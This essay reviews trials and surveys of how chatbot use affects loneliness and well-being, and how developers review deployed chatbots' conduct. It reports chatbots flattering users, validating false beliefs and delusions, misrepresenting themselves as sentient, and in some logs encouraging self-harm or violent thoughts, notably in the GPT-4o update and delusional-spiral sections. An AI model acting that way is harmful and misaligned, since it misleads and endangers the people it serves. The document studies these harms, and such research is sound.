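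In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier chats. About 89% finished the trial. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

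After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. If these trends had continued after the trial ended in the fourth week, participants would have rated the two equally engaging in about the seventh week.

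Developers usually train models on preferences that people express after a single interaction. Kirk and colleagues argue that this rewards warmth when it is most appealing, and in their data the warm versions' lead did shrink over the month. But the warm versions were still ahead at session 20, so a developer who waited a month for the same rating would still have rewarded warmth, though less. Asking how helpful the model was would have made more difference than waiting. Participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful on average, and the difference between them didn't change reliably over the month.

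While the appeal of the warm versions faded, signs of attachment grew. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in all conditions, but more steeply with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Participants also felt less and less understood by the AI over the month. Those who had used the warm versions ended the month nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A developer who treated that inclination as a sign of value would be misled even more than one who relied on first impressions.

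Kirk and colleagues then looked for people who missed the model more each week while liking it less. About 23% of participants fitted this description. The researchers estimate that one more person would fit it for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. Each person's trend in sadness is based on only four weekly answers, so the classification must be fairly noisy, and using it to single out people at risk would be premature.

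The warm versions had no detectable effect on psychosocial health. For emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, the estimated difference between warm and cold was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. This null result is much more informative than Fang and colleagues', because it rules out even an effect the size of Facebook's over four weeks. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connections, the estimate was a benefit of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin from a harm of 0.02 to a benefit of 0.10.

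The topic of conversation mattered slightly. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues found that the politics group was better off than people who had only one conversation, while the personal group was about the same. They suggest that emotional conversations with AI may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. However, they did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-conversation study. It would be surprising if a month of discussing politics improved emotional health, so the two samples may have differed, or people may have benefited from taking part in something every weekday.

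The effects also depended on how relationship-seeking the model was, and most peaked at a moderate λ of about 0.5. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was increasing. The typical 2025 model behaved like their test model at λ = 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to the least relationship-seeking end of the scale.

### An assistant that agrees

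Ruth's assistant is more agreeable than companionable. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested something close to her case in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or used no assigned AI. The assistants had the same instructions on tone and style and differed only in how they treated the user's views. They kept no memory of earlier conversations.

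People with the sycophantic assistant felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people with the neutral one. They also became less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They didn't spend less time with others, but their standard of comparison seems to have changed. People felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

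The researchers had planned to measure social satisfaction but registered it as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. The size of the effect is plausible compared with the others. The comparison is useful because a developer can choose whether to offer a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, but can't choose whether people use AI. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three assistants unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

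A further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, did not support one fear about Ruth. A single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. It is still unknown whether two hundred such conversations would.

This trial and the one by Kirk and colleagues are the most useful kind for conduct review because they connect something a reviewer can see in a transcript to a later effect on the user. A reviewer who marks replies down for unearned agreement now has some evidence that users are better off without it, at least over three weeks. No comparable evidence supports marking replies down for lacking warmth.

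### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can also randomly assign people to stop using chatbots. This avoids giving chatbots to people who don't want them, or having to find people who have never used one, which is increasingly difficult. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

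Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. That group also saw more people in person and reported more social support. Two weeks after the ban ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, the group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. Its members also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither of these last two differences had been significant at the end of the ban. Mood and broader well-being did not change reliably at either point.

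The competence and autonomy results are the best hint from any of these trials that an effect of AI use can appear after the exposure has ended, but they are only a hint, because an estimate can become statistically significant without changing much. The apparent growth in the effect on loneliness is also uncertain, because the first figure averages several surveys during the ban, while the second comes from one later survey that only 442 people answered, and the margins of error overlap widely.

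Attrition was also uneven. At the end of the ban, 86% of the long-abstinence group answered the survey, compared with 74% of the control group. At the follow-up, the figures were 76% and 66%. The bonuses probably explain much of the gap, since people earned $80 for giving up AI for two weeks and $5.71 for one day.

The larger bonus may have kept some people in the study who would otherwise have left. By a rough calculation, these people would make up about 14% of the long-abstinence group at the follow-up. To produce the whole 0.16 difference on their own, they would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations less lonely than the rest of their group, after adjusting for how lonely everyone was at the start. That is unlikely, although a smaller difference could account for part of the result. However, about a fifth of the people who were assigned to give up AI for two weeks and who finished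 the study used it anyway, which would tend to hide a real effect.

Participants knew they were giving up AI, and some may have expected to become more sociable. Zhao and colleagues had the control group abstain for a day partly to reduce this problem, but one day is obviously only a token period. Mood did not change, which is mildly reassuring, because participants who were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear would presumably have reported feeling happier too.

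The reduction in loneliness was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had been using ChatGPT. This fits better with the idea that habits build up slowly than with the idea that heavy daily use is the main danger. However, people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters differ from other people in many ways.

About 84% of these users used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When participants described how their social lives had changed during the ban, 42% reported little or no change. Some of the others said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work.

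If this explanation is right, conduct review would miss the harm completely. A reviewer who graded the assistant's recipe would find it accurate and polite. The harm is that the user didn't phone a parent, which no transcript shows. Ruth's two hundred evenings could look suspicious to a reviewer who read them together, but a year of good recipes would not. Only comparing what happens to people with and without the assistant can reveal this sort of effect.

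### Neutral and favourable trials

Other trials are more reassuring. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companionship app, or playing word games. They found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, four times the difference in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found during the ban.

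People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships. The main measure of this effect was distance from a neutral score, so it counted improvement and damage alike. The link is another correlation within a randomised trial, because the trial did not randomly assign people's impressions of Replika.

The most favourable of the longer trials tested Flourish, an app built around an AI well-being coach. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive emotion, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness fell slightly faster and their sense of belonging rose slightly. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

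Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The waiting list is a bigger concern because students on it received nothing new, so the comparison includes the effect of being given something, expecting it to work and filling in surveys about it. The chatbot is also only one part of the app, which prompts students to write journals, take walks and pay people compliments, and some of the benefit may come from those activities.

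Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another first-semester student chosen at random, or writing a brief journal entry each day. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* summarises the trial. According to 404 Media's article of the same title, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot. It also fell by about 2% among those who kept a journal. Students sent the chatbot and the human roughly the same number of messages, so the amount of texting doesn't explain the gap between the two texting groups.

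Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely if researchers ask them immediately after a chatbot conversation. But after two weeks in this trial, the benefit had shrunk to that of writing a one-sentence diary.

### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Exposure | Comparison | Loneliness or social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
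| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder version of the same model | No detectable difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | A neutral assistant | Less satisfying with a sycophantic assistant |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks without AI | 1 day without AI | Less lonely without AI |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Slightly less lonely with the app |
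| Li's trial with students | 2 weeks | A journal or a fellow student | Same as the journal, worse than the student |

Most of the disagreement comes from what the chatbot was compared with, shown in the third column. A chatbot can be slightly better than a place on a waiting list, no different from a word game or a diary, and worse than another person, all at once. Which comparison matters for Ruth depends on what she would otherwise do with her evenings. The trial with the fellow students is the most relevant if she would ring a friend, but the waiting list may be closer if she would lie awake going over the quarrel.

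Products differ too. Flourish directs its users back to other people and is supposed to end each conversation with something for them to do. Replika is meant to be good company in itself. People use ChatGPT mostly for tasks, and Zhao and colleagues found signs that it replaces the small exchanges that used to go with those tasks. An average across the three would not describe any of them accurately. The model inside a product also matters, as Kirk and colleagues showed by changing only the manner of one model.

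The trials are similar in length, so length does not explain much of the difference between their results. The trial in the table with the most favourable result was also the longest, at six weeks, but it had the weakest comparison. Within trials, effects changed over time. The appeal of warm models faded over twenty sessions, and giving up AI made a growing difference to how much people socialised from day to day. These trends were still under way when the measurements stopped, so nobody knows where they would have levelled off.

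A year-long trial would be the obvious next step. Keeping 1,570 people off AI for a year would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations if nobody dropped out. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, this would cost about $3.3 million, which an AI company could easily afford. It would be much harder to find 1,570 people who resembled ordinary users and were willing to go without AI for a year, and to stop a fifth of them from secretly using it at work.

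## Year-long surveys of chatbot users

Surveying people who already use chatbots is far easier than keeping people away from them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners. About a year later they surveyed 439 of them again. They paid each participant $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, a total of about $9,100, whereas a trial that kept people off AI for a year would cost millions. Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, can cover effects that take too long to appear in the shorter trials. But people choose how much to use a chatbot, so researchers have to infer cause and effect largely from the order of events.

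### Which came first

The cross-lagged coefficients in a panel analysis are b and d in these two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use + everything else

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness + everything else

If chatbots make people lonelier, b should be positive. If lonely people turn to chatbots and the chatbots do them no harm, d should be positive and b should be zero. This second pattern is *reverse causation*, and a one-time survey can't distinguish it from harm.

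Even with several surveys, b can mislead because it mixes differences between people with changes within each person, and the two can be opposite. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more skilled, but any typist who speeds up makes more. To find out whether the assistant is harming Ruth, a developer needs to compare her months of heavy use with her months of light use, rather than compare her with people who have always used chatbots less and have perhaps always had more friends.

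An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 70% of the variation in both use and loneliness comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest varies randomly from one survey to the next. Suppose also that people who usually use chatbots more are usually lonelier (a correlation of 0.3), but neither affects the other. The first equation still gives b a value of about 0.07, because one survey measures a person's usual loneliness imperfectly and her chatbot use gives some further information about it.

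Researchers can deal with this by splitting each answer into two parts:

answer = the person's usual level + her departure from it at this survey

Researchers use a *random-intercept model* to separate each person's usual levels of chatbot use and loneliness from departures from those levels. They then ask whether an unusual rise in use precedes an unusual rise in loneliness. The model needs at least three surveys, because two are too few to tell a usual level from a departure. It removes the effects of everything about a person that stays constant, but not of things that change during the study, such as a quarrel with a sister.

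### Four surveys of two thousand adults

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults four times over twelve months. The following details come from Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes, including conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

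The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and with a broader measure of social connection.

| | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Did feeling worse predict more chatbot use four months later? | Yes | Yes |
| Did more chatbot use predict feeling worse four months later? | Yes | No significant association |

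Folk told 404 Media that changes in chatbot use had a "small effect" on later isolation, and isolation had an effect of similar size on later chatbot use. He advised against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be driving their chatbot use. The paper also urges caution because its analyses were exploratory.

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger, since the pattern appeared on both measures. It also fits with a study of students by Huang and colleagues, summarised in *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI*. In that study, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, mainly among those who used it for escape or social contact.

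The evidence of harm is weaker because it appeared on only one of the two measures. If chatbots had no effect and the two tests were independent, at least one would be significant about 10% of the time. Dunn gives a reasonable explanation for the split in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, where she describes social connection as part of a more stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect a chatbot to reshape in a few months. The two results may not conflict, because a small effect can easily be significant on one measure and not on another.

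Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including moving home, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent, so that they could adjust for them. Ruth's quarrel would probably not count as one, so the adjustment would not remove its influence.

Only 979 people, or 46%, answered all four surveys, and another 466 answered three. As with any cross-lagged coefficient, a "small effect" could also understate the harm to someone like Ruth who keeps up her use.

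### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues studied heavier and more personal use. Their participants were Americans who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. The researchers measured how intensively people used the app, whether they used it for companionship, and how readily they told it personal things. They measured well-being by averaging the answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

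The analysis separated two routes from early use to later well-being. The indirect route runs through later use, and its size is the product of the first two columns below. The direct route covers everything else. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Measure of use | Early use to later use | Later use to later well-being | Indirect route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
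| Companionship, from people's own descriptions | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Companionship, from set questions | 0.23 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

None of the direct associations was statistically significant. For intensity, the plausible range ran from −0.13 to 0.06, so the study can't rule out a moderate harm. The indirect associations were tiny, though they were significant except when the researchers measured companionship with set questions. Using the app one standard deviation more than average at the start was associated, through the indirect path, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

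The indirect route also depends on a step with no time order, because people reported their later use and their later well-being in the same survey. The second column is therefore a correlation at a single moment, adjusted for where people started. Heavy use may have made people unhappy, but someone who became unhappy in the eleventh month could also have turned to the app in the twelfth. By a rough calculation, the analysis would give −0.08 even if use had no effect on well-being, provided that people used the app 0.15 standard deviations more for each standard deviation by which their well-being was lower. Folk and Dunn's results suggest that people do respond this way. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on conversational AI, makes the same general point about studies that trace a chain of causes through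 answers given at one time.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address the problem with a simulation. They estimated each person's use at some point during the year by mixing that person's first and last answers, added random noise, and ran the analysis again. The association with well-being stayed negative for every mixture but weakened as they gave more weight to the first answer. One would expect this if recent use matters most, but also if unhappiness at the end of the year was driving use at that time. Any mixture that includes the last answer also includes any reverse causation that affected it.

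The researchers attribute the harm to time with chatbots replacing time with people. Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). But the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether people had cut back or had always seen few others. They write in the abstract that the links were "mainly explained" by lower in-person interaction, but the results don't support this. Multiplying the two figures gives −0.02, less than a third of the total association of about −0.08. Most of the association (−0.06) remained, though it was no longer statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence for displacement, because participants they randomly assigned to give up AI saw more people in person.

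Almost half of the panel had already used Character.AI for more than a year at the first survey. If the app had harmed them in their first few months, that harm was already part of their starting well-being, which the analysis adjusted for.

### Who came back, and who had stopped

Only 37% of the participants answered both surveys, mainly because the researchers couldn't contact most of the others. About 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Of the roughly 480 who remained, more than 90% took part.

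Those who returned were still a skewed group, because heavier users and happier people were more likely to drop out. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each extra standard deviation of use at the start, and 27% lower for each extra standard deviation of well-being. Comparing simple averages between the surveys is therefore misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned.

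Zhang and colleagues used a *Heckman correction* to adjust for people who did not return. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their answers at the start and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific. They then used that estimate to calculate an extra term for the main equations, which is largest for people who returned despite a low estimated chance. These people probably have something unmeasured in common, and the term is meant to absorb some of its influence.

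The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is unrelated to their well-being. The number of completed tasks seems to fit only partly, since experienced survey-takers were much more likely to come back, but people who fill in surveys all day may also see fewer friends, which could affect their well-being. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from causes they didn't observe.

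Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using the app. The main analysis scored them zero for use, companionship and disclosure, so it treated a woman who quit because the app made her miserable the same as one who quit because she had met somebody. The researchers repeated the analysis without these 108 people and describe the results as highly consistent. The direction was the same, but the indirect association doubled to −0.06 for intensity and grew from −0.02 to −0.06 for self-disclosure. The sizes therefore depend a good deal on how people who left are counted, though they are small either way.

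### Students over one semester

A third panel, which lasted only about four months, found both a benefit and a possible harm. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed students at four colleges in China three times, about eight weeks apart. Of the 1,500 students who started, 1,200 gave usable answers to all three surveys. Hu used statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for" to measure how supported students felt by AI, but did not measure how much they used it.

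Students who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of support. Between the first and second surveys, the association was only −0.04 and not statistically significant. Feeling supported by AI also predicted more social anxiety eight weeks later, by 0.16 standard deviations in both intervals, and socially anxious students tended to become lonelier.

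The apparent benefit was concentrated among students who already had good support from family and friends. Among them, each standard deviation of AI support was associated with 0.29 standard deviations less loneliness. Among students with little support, the group people most hope chatbots will help, the figure was 0.02 and not significant.

Hu tried to separate changes within students from lasting differences between them, but the random-intercept model didn't reach a stable solution. The reported coefficients therefore mix the two. They also depend on the adjustments used. The association between AI support and later loneliness was −0.09 with few adjustments and −0.17 with all of them. Hu recruited whole classes without recording which class each student was in, so the margins of error are probably too narrow.

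Attrition seems to have been less of a problem, because the students who dropped out closely resembled those who stayed. But some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The share of students above the threshold for moderate depression rose from 55% in the second survey to 73% in the third, while the average score (12.39 to 12.45) and its spread barely changed. The study deserves less weight than the other two until somebody explains this discrepancy.

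### What a developer could have done

These results came too late to correct the models that people had used. Zhang and colleagues began their first survey in September 2024, finished the second in May 2026 and published in September 2026. A developer that replaced its model every six weeks would have gone through about seventeen versions in those two years. Folk and Dunn's paper appeared in March 2026. Folk's doctoral thesis, *When, why and for whom do social chatbots provide feelings* (2025), available from August 2025, already has a chapter on the long-term effects of AI companionship. If that chapter uses the same survey, participants gave their first answers no later than the summer of 2024.

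The results also don't describe any particular version of a chatbot. Folk and Dunn asked about social use of chatbots in general, so OpenAI couldn't tell from their findings whether ChatGPT was better or worse than its competitors. Zhang and colleagues studied only Character.AI but had no access to its record of model updates or changes in moderation. Their participants also joined at different times over a year, so one person's twelve months on the app may have involved quite different models from another's.

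It is hard to tell from these studies what the chatbots did wrong. Folk and Dunn suspect that easy but shallow conversations with chatbots crowd out better ones with people. Zhang and colleagues mention excessive affirmation, emotional appeals and attempts to prolong conversations, all of which other researchers have described. In a Stanford University article (2026) about an earlier study, members of the same team add that a chatbot can't share anything personal in return. None of the three panel studies looked at the conversations themselves, so they can't show which of these explanations is right.

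The explanations call for different remedies. A developer could train an assistant to agree less or to let conversations end, but these changes might not help if the harm comes from time away from friends. Cutting back all social conversation would be a crude response, since the coefficient is small and uncertain, and it might take something useful from people who already have good friends. The surveys give developers a better reason to test a specific change in a trial than to adopt it.

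A developer could also run a much more informative panel than any of these researchers, because it knows which version each user talked to and when. With users' consent, it could link their survey answers to reviewers' grades of their conversations, ask about in-person time in every survey, and keep contacting people who stop using the product. The results would still arrive late and be confounded, but they would at least concern particular kinds of conduct.

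The Association for Psychological Science reports an experiment in which Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with an AI system, and the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Helping people prepare in this way may be worth including in the conduct that reviewers check. A reviewer could check whether Ruth's assistant ever helped her plan what to say to her sister, and a panel could then record whether she rang.

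## Reviewing what deployed chatbots say

Before reviewers can check whether an assistant helped someone plan a hard conversation, the developer must decide what counts as helping, whose conversations to read, who will read them, and how bad the results must be to prompt action. Most weaknesses of conduct review come from one of these decisions.

Reviewing starts with a written standard, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published an unusually detailed one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) contains scales for three ways a conversation could "disempower" a user: distorting her beliefs, making her moral judgements for her, or taking over her decisions. Each scale runs from none through mild and moderate to severe. On the scale for beliefs, ordinary sycophancy is mild, validating questionable beliefs is moderate, and confirming delusions is severe. Ruth's assistant,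 which keeps endorsing her account of her sister, would probably score mild or moderate.

Next, the developer needs a sample of conversations. Real ones show what users encounter, but serious failures are rare among them, so large developers also use test conversations, which can concentrate on hard cases. The failure rate on hard cases doesn't show how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

People or models then grade the sample, and the developer measures how well the graders agree. Raw percentages can be misleading here. Two graders who each marked 5% of replies as bad by rolling dice would agree on 90.5% of them, because most replies would pass both times. Researchers therefore often report a *kappa*, which corrects for chance:

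kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

Finally, the developer decides which results block a release. Without such a threshold, the developer just weighs a bad grade against good results elsewhere, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

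The update combined the reward based on users' ratings with several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The model scored well on the standard test sets, including those for behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But none of the tests OpenAI ran before launch tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had turned this into a test that a new version had to pass. The safety evaluations that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users.

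The hands-on testers came closest to catching the sycophancy, although OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for it and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Some of them reported a vague unease, but OpenAI relied instead on two sets of favourable numbers.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and late on Sunday they tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

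In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That is probably a better target than a same-day thumbs-up, but it still only measures satisfaction, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues people still found the warmer chatbots more engaging after a month. In its fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI made the more useful promise to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when trials with users looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and consider an early-access phase for volunteers.

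The episode is good evidence that early approval from users can mislead a developer, and that experienced readers can notice problems the numbers don't show. Because it is a single case, it is weaker evidence that developers should generally trust such readers over the numbers. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, and most of those updates are fine, blocking every update that makes them uneasy would stop many good releases. A written test for sycophancy might also have caught the problem without relying on intuition.

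The episode also did not involve a late outcome. OpenAI's account includes no measurement of whether the people who used the update were worse off by the summer.

### How often conversations go wrong

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which tried to measure emotional conversations across ChatGPT. The researchers ran 25 automated classifiers over more than three million conversations. Each classifier prompts a language model with one question, such as whether the assistant called the user by a pet name. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations.

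The researchers focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, defined as anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of messages on at least one day. They analysed about 6,000 who mostly used English. For most classifiers, most of these users had a positive result in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The rates rose steeply in the top tenth and passed 50% for a few people. An average for the whole platform would hide the people with high rates, much as the average hid the vulnerable 2% in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

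Phang and colleagues had some evidence that the classifiers measured something real. About 400 of the people they studied had also filled in a survey, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more often. But emotional language isn't necessarily a sign of harm. A person who tells ChatGPT about a bereavement would trigger several classifiers even if the conversation helped her.

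Sharma and colleagues looked more directly for bad conduct. From 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, they used a small model to discard those with no bearing on the standard. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,000 or so. It rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were much worse than average. About 8% of them were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three scales, compared with under 1% in software development.

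Ruth's case closely matches the typical problem they describe. The beliefs most often at risk were about what other people think and feel, usually because the assistant agreed with what the user already believed. In some conversations the assistant labelled a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's account. Some users sent messages the assistant had drafted and came back to say they should have trusted their own intuition.

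These rates affect how a developer should choose its sample. With 430 random conversations, a developer could detect a doubling of fairly common bad replies, but would have only about a 28% chance of including any conversation with a severe distortion of beliefs. If the developer instead drew 430 conversations about relationships, about 34 would be rated moderate or severe.

False alarms are also a serious problem when failures are rare. Suppose 760 in every million conversations are severe, and a grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. In a million conversations, it will flag 684 correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. A small change in how readily the grader flags conversations could then look like a large change in the assistant's conduct.

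The same study compared conduct with users' ratings in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, often with signs of regret. Thumbs-down ratings may therefore catch harms that users notice but miss false beliefs, since users who hold them have no reason to object. The comparison doesn't measure how the same people would have rated a better reply.

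Another approach is to start with people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 such users, all of whom had shown signs of delusional thinking. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A model labelled each message using 28 codes the researchers had developed by reading logs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient.

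The researchers manually checked every message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts towards others, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts about a third of the time.

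These figures describe 19 people whom the researchers selected because they had been harmed, so the figures can't show how common such conversations are. Without logs from similar users who weren't harmed, they also can't show which behaviour caused the harm. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Jared Moore's careful statement that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

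In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that these estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

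### Whether graders agree

The most discouraging evidence comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists graded 360 replies that language models had written to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training, the same instructions and a shared rubric with eight factors. Even so, they agreed little, and they agreed least on suicide and self-harm, where agreement matters most. The *intraclass correlation*, which measures agreement as roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the replies and not from the graders, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the factor, and researchers usually want at least 0.40.

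Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different priorities and weren't being careless. Some put immediate safety first, others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged, and others to cultural context. A reply that quickly gives a crisis line number might seem responsible to the first group and dismissive to the second.

Other researchers have found better agreement. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's replies were, and two clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.41. The table also includes two of the studies already described.

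| Graders | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists | Safety and quality of a reply, on eight factors | Intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30 |
| The audit framework's 27 clinicians | How concerning a reply was | Correlation 0.41, intraclass correlation 0.31 |
| OpenAI's clinicians | Whether a reply was desirable | 71% to 77% the same |
| Moore and colleagues' research team | Whether a message showed a named behaviour | Kappa 0.61 |

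OpenAI's percentages look the best but may not be. Its 71% to 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if its clinicians marked half of the replies as undesirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if they marked a fifth.

Graders seem to agree more on whether a reply did a particular thing than on whether it was good, though Moore's team also had the advantage of having written the codes themselves. A developer can therefore improve agreement by asking narrower questions, such as whether the assistant asked for the sister's side of the story. However, an assistant can more easily satisfy a narrow question with a stock sentence.

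More graders help too. If single graders have an intraclass correlation of ICC, the average of k graders has a reliability of

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

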